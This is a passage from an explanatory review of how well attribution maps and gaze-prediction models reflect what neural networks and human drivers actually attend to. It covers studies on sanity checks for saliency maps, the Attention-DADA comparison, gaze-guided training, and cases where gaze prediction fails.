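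The comparison is rough because the alarm times cover a larger set of videos, but the network seems to have typically sounded its alarm about a second before a crash object appeared. It probably reacted at first to something else, such as the setting, even if its later maps highlighted the right cars.

### Sanity checks for the maps themselves

An attribution map can look convincing and reveal almost nothing about what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests:

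- Replace the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting from the last layer. If the map hardly changes, it can't show what the network learned.
- Train a second network on the same pictures with shuffled labels, so that it has to memorise them. If its maps look like the original network's, they don't depend on the real relationship between pictures and labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no training.

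Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird in Input × Gradient maps after randomising many layers, because multiplying a picture by random numbers leaves much of it visible. If two pixels have values of 0.9 and 0.1 and their gradients are random numbers of similar size, the first pixel's attribution will typically be nine times as large. The ranking of the maps' values also stayed similar when they ignored plus and minus signs, but with the signs included, the similarity disappeared almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

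Later work questioned which methods should fail. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the model, and that some of the original results may be skewed because the tests discarded the signs. Neither paper disputes that a useful map has to depend on the model. But passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change when the weights change and still be wrong.

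### The Attention-DADA study

In *Mind the Gap* (March 2026), Ryu and Wallraven compared people and vision-language models on accident prediction. They built their dataset, Attention-DADA, from 100 DADA-2000 videos, half of which show an accident. They removed the last half-second before the collision (or before the end of a safe video) and cut the preceding six seconds into five two-second clips, each overlapping the next by one second.

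Thirty licensed drivers watched all 500 clips in random order while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. After each clip, they pressed a key to say whether an accident would happen in the next few seconds. Five models from 2025 did the same task with six differently worded prompts.

The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for accident clips and safe clips. F1 weights precision and recall equally. Guessing at random gives about 0.5, and always answering "no accident" gives 0.33. The columns show how many seconds before the event each clip began and ended.

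| | 6.5–4.5 | 5.5–3.5 | 4.5–2.5 | 3.5–1.5 | 2.5–0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| GPT-o4-mini | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| InternVL-3 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

People started below the two closed models but improved much faster. Agreement among people also rose, from a Fleiss' kappa of 0.13 to 0.77 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), while each model's agreement with itself across prompts stayed below 0.3. Ryu and Wallraven place the start of the performance gap at 3.5 seconds before the event, but the gap is clear only in the last two columns.

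To compare attention, they had to use the three open models, because Input × Gradient needs access to a model's internal values. They divided each frame into seven types of region: flat surfaces such as roads, people, vehicles, traffic signs and lights, buildings and other structures, vegetation, and sky. They ranked the types by average attribution and, separately, by average gaze, then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

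$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{21}$$

Seven types make 21 pairs. $C$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. If the rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent types, the result is $(20-1)/21$, or 0.90.

InternVL-3, the best open model, agreed with people less than they agreed with each other, by a similar margin in every time window. In the examples Ryu and Wallraven show, the model matched people well when their priorities stayed stable and poorly when people turned to something new, such as an overpass. A fixed ranking with vehicles near the top might produce the same pattern.

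Region types are also a coarse measure. A model that relies on a parked van and a driver who watches the car about to crash can both rank vehicles first. Input × Gradient can reflect the picture's own brightness, so repeating the comparison with randomised weights would show how much of the agreement comes from what the model has learned.

### Did human gaze help the models?

Ryu and Wallraven also gave the models versions of the videos that emphasised the places people had looked at. They describe strengthening those places in their methods section but blurring the surroundings in their results section, so the exact treatment is unclear. The emphasis improved the open models by about 4% and the closed ones by less than 1%. For InternVL-3, average F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.49, a small change given that its scores had confidence intervals of at least ±0.10 across the prompts.

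Written instructions such as "Pay special attention to the vehicle" helped more, by 7% for open models and 6.5% for closed ones. Despite the small gains in accuracy, neither kind of guidance noticeably changed how well InternVL-3's maps agreed with human gaze.

Finally, they tested whether agreement with gaze was higher on clips the model predicted well. They did this for accident and safe videos, each with no guidance, visual guidance and written guidance. Only one of the six comparisons showed a significant difference, which could be due to chance. On safe videos with written guidance, the average tau was 0.48 for the clips predicted more accurately and 0.36 for the others, which means that about 15.5 and 14.2 of the 21 pairs were in the same order. No comparison on accident videos, where using the right evidence matters most, showed a significant difference.

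The models are more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with newer ones. Current models may predict these accidents better, but higher accuracy alone wouldn't show that they use the same evidence as people.

### Agreement from the middle of the picture

A model can also match gaze by favouring the centre of the picture. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, measured how much this contributes to the match. They compared gaze with models' attention weights, which determine how much information a model takes from each part of the picture as it writes a description. Of the 49 participants, 22 described the same 200 pictures, and the rest described what someone in each picture was paying attention to.

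To remove the effect of the centre, the researchers used a partial correlation:

$$r_{mg\cdot c} = \frac{r_{mg} - r_{mc}\,r_{gc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{mc}^2)(1-r_{gc}^2)}}$$

Here $m$ is the model's map, $g$ is a person's gaze map and $c$ is the average gaze map from the other pictures. For a small captioning model called CNN-LSTM, the correlations were about 0.22 between $m$ and $g$, 0.55 between $m$ and $c$, and 0.23 between $g$ and $c$. The formula gives about 0.12, roughly half the original correlation between $m$ and $g$.

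The table shows agreement in the description task as a percentage of the agreement between people, which they also recalculated after removing the centre:

| Map | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average gaze map from other pictures | 94% | −3% |
| CNN-LSTM | 89% | 54% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 94% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66% | 32% |

Before the correction, Molmo matched human gaze about as well as a map that contains no information about the picture, but afterwards it did far better than the map. Agreement with gaze can therefore be informative, but only when compared with a suitable baseline.

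CNN-LSTM also spread its attention almost evenly over all 196 parts of the picture, whereas people's gaze covered the equivalent of about 26. It still scored well because the measure depends only on how the attention values rank. Since the model takes nearly the same amount of information from every part, it hardly relies on the places people look at.

### Training networks to match people

If agreement with people reflected better use of evidence, training a network to agree with them might make it more accurate. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, using maps from ClickMe, a game in which people mark the parts of a picture that matter for recognising the object. These maps record deliberate choices, not gaze. In pictures of animals, players mostly marked parts of the face.

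Fel and colleagues first compared the ClickMe maps with gradients from 84 image classifiers. The best-matching classifier reached only 38% of the agreement between people. Among classifiers more accurate than that one, higher accuracy went with a weaker match. Only half of the 84 matched people better than the average ClickMe map did, which is brightest near the middle.

They then added a penalty to training, called the neural harmonizer:

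$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_i \big\lVert z(P_i\,g)^+ - z(P_i\,\phi)^+ \big\rVert$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong labels, $g$ is the network's gradient map and $\phi$ is the human map. $P_i$ blurs and shrinks both maps to several sizes, $z$ puts them on the same scale, and the plus sign keeps only their above-average parts. The full formula also has a standard term that keeps the weights small. For ViT, an image transformer, agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6% and accuracy rose by 4%. Agreement also rose much higher for EfficientNetB0, but its accuracy barely improved.

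The rise in agreement is unsurprising, since the penalty directly discourages disagreement. A separate experiment by Fel and colleagues is more persuasive. They showed people and networks pictures with only some of the important parts visible and asked whether each contained an animal. As more parts appeared, the harmonized ViT's accuracy rose in a more human-like way than the ordinary ViT's, although nobody had trained it to do so.

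*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) again reports that the most accurate networks match ClickMe maps less well, because they rely on background textures and even written labels in the pictures. Some of these cues may be shortcuts that fail elsewhere, but others could be valid. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also uses ClickMe as a benchmark. Its networks include a pretrained component whose gradients could dominate the maps, so it needed a different way to compute the maps. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) tests a related training method that discourages a network from relying on anything outside regions people have marked.

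*Gaze-VLM* (2025) used real human gaze to train a vision-language model's attention on recordings from head-worn cameras. The share of the model's ten most attended patches that fell within human gaze rose from 42% to 68%, and its performance also improved. The paper attributes much of the improvement to the closer match, but the fact that both improved doesn't establish that one caused the other.

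Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, separated them better. They recorded gaze in 7,109 trials in which people read charts, counted objects or searched pictures. They then trained Qwen3-VL-8B to write out its reasoning and give a location in the picture for each step. The last column shows how well those locations predict human fixations, compared with spreading the predictions evenly:

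| Training examples | Accuracy | Match with gaze (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.5% | 0.46 |
| A reasoning step for every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 |
| The same, with fixations from other trials | 55.8% | 0.01 |
| Reasoning without gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 |
| Fixations as optional hints | 65.3% | 0.84 |

Matching gaze most closely barely improved accuracy, and replacing the fixations with unrelated ones didn't change that accuracy. Using gaze as a loose guide worked best, perhaps because people look back at places to refresh their memory, which a model doesn't need to do.

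After further training that rewarded correct answers and used no gaze, the last two versions both reached 68.8% accuracy. The one that had started with gaze hints still matched people better (1.15 bits against 0.99), and more of its locations were on or near the things it described (84% against 80%). Gaze can therefore make a model's stated evidence more reliable even when accuracy stays the same. But the locations the model writes down may differ from the ones that determine its answer.

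### Changing the evidence

Altering the picture tests what a model relies on more directly. If $f$ is the alarm score and $x_R$ is the picture $x$ with region $R$ changed, the effect of the region is:

$$\Delta_R = f(x) - f(x_R)$$

Suppose editing out the motorbike lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.3, while editing out a parked car of the same size lowers it only to 0.78. The motorbike then clearly affected the prediction, whatever the attribution map looked like. The edit should fill the gap with realistic road, because a grey box could change the score simply because it looks strange.

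This shows that the motorbike affects the model's output, but not why. The model might raise the alarm for any motorbike, and its map would still match the gaze of a driver who is watching this one pull out. Researchers could test this by leaving the motorbike in place and changing only its direction of travel. If the score stays at 0.8 when the motorbike is turning away, the model is using the wrong evidence even though its map highlights the right place.

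A small effect is harder to interpret. If the car ahead is braking for the motorbike, either cue alone may be enough to trigger an alarm, and removing one would change little. Researchers would have to remove each cue separately and then both together.

The same method can show whether a mismatch with gaze is a fault. Drivers rarely need to look directly at lane markings to stay in their lane, so a network that relies on the markings may differ from the drivers' gaze map and still be right. Karim and colleagues point out that people look at one spot at a time and can miss things, while a network can process the whole frame. If moving a marking changes the network's prediction as the new road layout warrants, the marking is valid evidence. To test whether people use it too, researchers could blur the marking only while a viewer is looking elsewhere and check whether the viewer's predictions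 get worse.

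## When does gaze prediction fail to show what people attend to?

A driver can look straight at a motorcycle and still pull out in front of it, or start braking for a car without having looked at it. A gaze model could predict every fixation correctly in both cases and still misrepresent what the driver noticed. Predictions can also fail because the model was trained on the gaze of people with a different task or different habits.

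### Looking without noticing

In *The 'Saw but Forgot' error*, Robbins, Allen and colleagues (2019) tested drivers' memory for approaching vehicles in a simulator built around a real car. Drivers came to a crossroads with one vehicle approaching from each side. In the last of three experiments, 45 people wore eye-tracking glasses. The researchers first estimated the distance at which each driver would pull out half the time, then had the vehicles approach from that distance. As soon as the driver began to pull out, the screens went white and the driver had to say what had been coming.

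Each driver did this twice with a car and a motorcycle approaching. They failed to report the motorcycle on 16 of these 90 occasions (18%). The glasses showed that they had fixated 11 of the 16 unreported motorcycles.

In those 11 cases, the drivers had looked at the motorcycle for about as long as they did when they reported it. But they pulled out an average of 2.2 seconds after their last look at it, compared with 1.0 second when they reported it, and they made more large head movements in between (1.55 against 0.64). Robbins and colleagues suggest that the drivers had seen the motorcycle and then forgotten it while checking the rest of the junction.

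The longer delay fits that explanation, but there were only eleven cases, and a memory test can't rule out that some drivers never registered the motorcycle. A gaze model has the same problem either way, because the recording shows the driver looking at the motorcycle just before pulling out in front of it. An awareness map that fades over time, like MAAD's, suits this situation better than a gaze map.

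### Noticing without looking

People can also attend to something before they look directly at it. *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks*, a systematic review from 2022, cites an experiment in which drivers responded to a hazard before they fixated it. They had located the hazard with peripheral vision, and waiting to fixate it would have delayed their response.

Serious hazards may be especially easy to detect in peripheral vision. *Measuring Driver Perception* cites an experiment with still road scenes in which people detected critical hazards earlier than moderate ones, and further from where they were looking. *Context-dependent modulation of spatial attention*, a 2025 study, separated attention from gaze by testing licensed drivers' responses to things in the periphery while they kept their eyes on a central object.

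The 2022 review therefore warns against assuming that people are unaware of anything they didn't look at directly. For example, distracted drivers look less at roadside billboards and fail to recognise them later, but distraction affects their driving less. They may have identified the billboards in peripheral vision and chosen to ignore them, although the review reports no known test of this idea.

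*Measuring Driver Perception* combines eye tracking with the car's tracking of other road users to calculate how close the driver's gaze came to each one. This is a finer measure than whether the driver fixated them. A driver is more likely to have missed a pedestrian who was never within 40 degrees of their gaze than one who was 4 degrees away. But even looking straight at a road user doesn't guarantee awareness, as the forgotten motorcycles show.

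### A change of task

DeepGaze II learned from people who had no assigned task. *Task-dependence in scene perception* tested its predictions on 32 students who stood in front of a large screen wearing mobile eye trackers. They looked at photographs for eight seconds each while counting people, counting animals, guessing the country or guessing the time of day. The scores are in bits per fixation above a uniform prediction:

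| Task | DeepGaze II | Other viewers doing the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the country | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Guess the time of day | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Count people | 0.43 | 1.19 |
| Count animals | −0.10 | 0.75 |

DeepGaze II predicts the same map of fixations for a picture whatever the viewer is doing. When viewers were counting animals, that map predicted their fixations slightly worse than spreading the probability evenly across the picture. When viewers were counting people, their fixations were the easiest to predict from one another's, but DeepGaze II predicted them worse than the fixations of viewers who were guessing the country or the time.

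The −0.10 probably exaggerates the model's failure, for two reasons. The researchers shrank the pictures to 128 by 128 pixels, or about three pixels per degree from side to side, so small animals and faces probably disappeared. They also included a centre bias in the predictions, but people counting animals looked further from the centre than anyone else for most of the eight seconds.

Comparing human fixations across tasks gives a fairer idea of how much the task matters. A map of where people looked while guessing the country scored about 0.44 bits at predicting the fixations of people counting animals, compared with 0.75 for a map from others who were also counting animals. Even a perfect record of where people look during one task can be only mediocre at predicting where they look during another.

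Some tasks affect gaze prediction less. In Hayes and Henderson's memorising and rating tasks, each of the three deep models, combined with closeness to the centre, still distinguished fixated from unfixated places 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Salience bias during visual search in natural scenes*, a conference abstract, reports that salient features still bias people's fixations during a search.

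### The dispute over meaning

Gaze models work from visual features, but people may look at something because of what it means. Hayes and Henderson tried to measure this with patch ratings, which are combined into a meaning map.

These maps predicted fixations better than a simple saliency model did. *Meaning and Attentional Guidance in Scenes*, a 2019 review by the researchers behind the method, reports that this held even when viewers had to count bright patches, a task for which meaning is useless. The researchers concluded that meaning guides gaze.

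Pedziwiatr, Kümmerer and colleagues (2021), in *Meaning maps and saliency models based on deep convolutional neural networks*, questioned whether the maps measure meaning at all. They recorded the fixations of 20 people looking freely at 36 indoor scenes and compared them with several kinds of map:

| Map | Median correlation with fixations |
|---|---|
| DeepGaze II | 0.83 |
| Meaning map | 0.77 |
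| AWS, a model using simple features | 0.73 |
| GBVS, the simple model in the earlier studies | 0.62 |

Researchers have argued that if meaning guides gaze and meaning maps measure it, the maps should predict gaze better than every model that uses only visual features. The maps did better than GBVS but worse than DeepGaze II.

Pedziwiatr and colleagues then compared each scene with a version in which one object was out of place, such as a flip-flop instead of a hairbrush on a bathroom sink. People looked more at that part of the scene when the object didn't belong there, but neither DeepGaze II nor the meaning maps gave it a significantly higher value. Pedziwiatr and colleagues concluded that both respond to visual features that often accompany meaning.

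Henderson, Hayes and colleagues (2021), in *Meaning maps capture the density of local semantic features in scenes*, replied that the maps can miss one kind of meaning and still capture another. The maps are supposed to show how much meaning each small area has by itself, and a flip-flop is just as recognisable on a sink as on a beach. A score similar to DeepGaze II's also doesn't show that the maps contain the same information as that model.

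Some experimental evidence suggests that deep saliency models can miss changes in a scene's meaning. *Meaning maps detect the removal of local semantic scene content* describes a test that distorted part of a picture to remove its meaning while keeping its visual features. The meaning maps detected the loss, but the deep saliency models did not.

In *Semantic object-scene inconsistencies affect eye movements, but not in the way predicted* (Pedziwiatr, Kümmerer and colleagues, 2022), raters saw each patch next to the whole scene, so they could tell that the flip-flop was out of place. The new maps still gave out-of-place objects no higher value. In a second experiment with many more raters, these objects even got slightly lower ratings than ordinary ones. People may look longer at an out-of-place object because it takes more time to recognise, but that would not explain why they also reached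 it sooner, after about five fixations instead of six.

Part of the dispute is about the word "meaning". The distortion test is good evidence that the ratings capture something the deep models miss, even though DeepGaze II was better at predicting fixations in ordinary scenes. But both the ratings and the deep models fail when an object's importance depends on what is around it. For example, a ladder is far more alarming in the middle of a motorway lane than on the roof of a van, but a model that responds mainly to the ladder's appearance could give it the same score in both places.

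*Eye movements during free viewing to maximize scene understanding* (December 2025) reports that people often looked at objects critical to understanding what was happening in a scene, and that both DeepGaze and meaning maps underestimated how often they did. According to the paper, DeepGaze should in principle be able to learn this, since it learns from human fixations.

### Missing the odd one out

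People find one red shape among many green ones almost at once, however many green shapes there are. In *Do Saliency Models Detect Odd-One-Out Targets?*, Kotseruba, Wloka and colleagues (2020) tested how well 20 saliency models, eight of them deep networks, find such odd shapes. They made 2,514 images, each a grid of 49 simple shapes in which one differed in colour, orientation or size. They searched each saliency map by going to its highest point, blocking out a small circle there and moving to the next-highest point, until they reached the odd shape.

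Most models missed more than half of the odd shapes within 25 steps. Checking the 49 shapes in each pattern in random order would find the odd one 51% of the time in 25 steps, so most models did no better than chance. With human fixation maps for 51 similar patterns from another dataset, the same procedure found the odd shape 98% of the time, after 13 steps on average. DeepGaze II, the best of the deep networks, found nearly 90% of the odd shapes, but only when it had 100 steps, about twice the number of shapes in a pattern.

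The models also performed poorly on 2,001 photographs of one odd object among similar ones. When the object differed in colour, DeepGaze II's highest saliency value on it was on average 1.32 times its highest value on the other objects. When it differed in some other way, such as shape or orientation, the ratio was 0.94, so the model predicted that the odd object would stand out slightly less than the rest. A car facing the wrong way in a line of traffic differs from the others in orientation.

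A shortage of training examples does not seem to explain the failure. MIT1003 contains only three such photographs, but adding images with odd shapes or objects to the training data hardly helped the two networks that Kotseruba and colleagues retrained. One network's success rate on the grids stayed between 44% and 46%, and the other's changed from 68% to between 64% and 72%, depending on which images they added.

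*Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (2019) reports that the odd items show up in the middle layers of deep saliency networks, but the final map never highlighted them, no matter how many layers the researchers fine-tuned. The information seems to get lost in the later layers.

Some later models have the same weakness. *Learning Saliency From Fixations* (2023) reports that UNISAL fails to respond to simple features and that its own model, SalTR, produces nearly random fixations around the centre of synthetic images. DeepGaze MSDB missed the broken circle in an example from Kümmerer and colleagues, which suggests that the problem remains, but one picture can't show how common it is. Researchers could find out by running the model on the 2,514 grids, or on *SID4VAM* (Berga, Fdez-Vidal and colleagues, 2019), a set of 230 synthetic images with 15 kinds of odd feature.

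*Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vision-language models could name the features that set one object apart from the rest. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 89.2 out of 100 on synthetic grids but only 47.6 on photographs. Dahou and colleagues describe this as a surprising failure to detect obvious oddities.

However, GPT-4o did no better on the photographs, scoring 47.3, when the prompt told it where the odd object was, so its main difficulty was probably naming the right differences rather than finding the object. An odd object in a photograph can differ in colour, shape and pattern at once, and the model had to choose the same features as the people who labelled the pictures. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so these scores may be a poor guide to current models.

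### What an average map hides

People differ consistently in how much they look at certain kinds of things, such as faces and text. De Haas and colleagues found this in 2019, and Linka and de Haas (2020) confirmed it in *OSIEshort* by recording 103 people looking freely at complex scenes in two sessions. About 40 to 100 pictures were enough to measure a person's preferences, and only the first two seconds of viewing seemed informative.

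An average map erases these preferences. Suppose half of all viewers make 60% of their fixations on faces and 20% on text, and the other half do the reverse. The average map gives both 40%, which describes nobody. Compared with a personal map, it loses this much per fixation for every viewer:

$$0.6\log_2\frac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.4} \approx 0.15 \text{ bits}$$

The remaining 20% of fixations go elsewhere in both groups, so they add nothing to the loss. A model could reach the usual human ceiling and still be wrong about every individual, because the other viewers' fixations, which set that ceiling, also average out to 40% and 40%.

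Where drivers look also depends on their experience. In *The Multiple Object Avoidance (MOA) task measures attention for action*, Mackenzie, Vernon and colleagues (2021) cite research showing that experienced drivers scan the road more widely from side to side than novices, and evidence that the two groups differ in how soon they look at early signs of a hazard. A map that averages the two groups would be too narrow for experienced drivers and too wide for novices. A few people's habits can also dominate a small dataset such as DR(eye)VE, which has only eight drivers.

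Even one person's fixations serve different purposes. *Detection, Inspection, Return* (2026) separates first looks at an object from inspection and from later returns to it. Across groups of viewers, maps of the same kind of fixation shared 86% to 94% of their variance, while maps of different kinds shared only 67%. Text, for instance, took up 18% of viewing time during inspection but only 10% during first looks. A high value on a road sign in a gaze map could therefore mean that the sign caught many drivers' eyes or that it took a long time to read.

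### Where drivers look and where they should look

Even a model that accurately predicts where drivers look may not be enough for a warning system, because drivers don't always look where they need to. If 2% of the recorded fixations at a junction fall on the side road, training pushes the model towards predicting 2%, whether or not that was enough for safety.

A model could learn such omissions from recordings like those of the 16 unreported motorcycles. In five of these cases, the driver never fixated the motorcycle before starting to pull out, so a model trained on those recordings would learn that drivers in this situation don't look at it. In the other 11, the driver looked at the motorcycle once and may have needed to look again. A system that compared drivers with this model would not flag someone who made the same mistake as unusual, especially if the mistake was common.

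Training on experts' gaze would remove some omissions. A model that learned only from drivers who scan widely and look early at developing hazards should make better suggestions than one that learned from everybody. BDD-A's viewers imagined being driving instructors, which is a step in this direction but doesn't give them an instructor's habits.

Experts' gaze is still an imperfect standard. An experienced driver may monitor a car in peripheral vision while a novice needs to look straight at it, so copying the expert's fixations could leave the novice less aware. Experts can also miss something in plain view while concentrating on something else, which is called inattentional blindness. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026), a paper on why people overlook AI edits in pictures, cites a 2013 study of this effect in expert observers by Drew, Võ and Wolfe.

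The alternative is to judge looks by their results. The value of looking at a place $x$ is the expected harm it prevents:

$$V(x) = E[\text{harm} \mid \text{no look at } x] - E[\text{harm} \mid \text{look at } x]$$

Suppose a vehicle is coming down the side road in 5% of approaches to a junction, and looking that way cuts a driver's chance of pulling out in front of it from 40% to 4%. Looking therefore prevents a dangerous conflict in $0.05 \times (0.40 - 0.04) = 1.8\%$ of approaches. That makes the look valuable even if drivers rarely make it, while a common look at an advertisement prevents no conflicts. A full calculation would also subtract the risk of looking away from the road ahead.

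Records of ordinary driving are a poor source for these values. In this example, 98% of drivers who didn't look would still cross without a conflict, so labels based on outcomes would mark nearly all omissions as safe. Drivers also tend to look around more in dangerous situations, which could make looking seem to cause crashes. Researchers would have to change where people look and measure what happens, as Pomarjanschi and colleagues did with cues pointing to pedestrians.

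Crashes are rare even in simulators, so a model would learn more easily from a more frequent outcome. The memory test at the crossroads could provide one, because it shows on every trial whether the driver still knew about each vehicle when it mattered. A model could learn to predict which vehicles drivers will fail to report, instead of where they will look. The test may change behaviour slightly, since drivers who expected it in the first experiment made longer fixations than those who didn't. It would also miss errors by drivers who know a vehicle is there but may pull out because they misjudge its distance.

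Training on outcome labels could also make a model's fixations less like people's. DRIVE, the agent trained with rewards for predicting accidents, did best at a setting where its fixations matched people's less closely. That is acceptable for a program watching a camera feed, but a system that advises drivers has to suggest glances that help a person, who sees sharply in only one place at a time. Its outcome labels would therefore have to come from people driving, with expert gaze as a starting point for deciding which glances to test.
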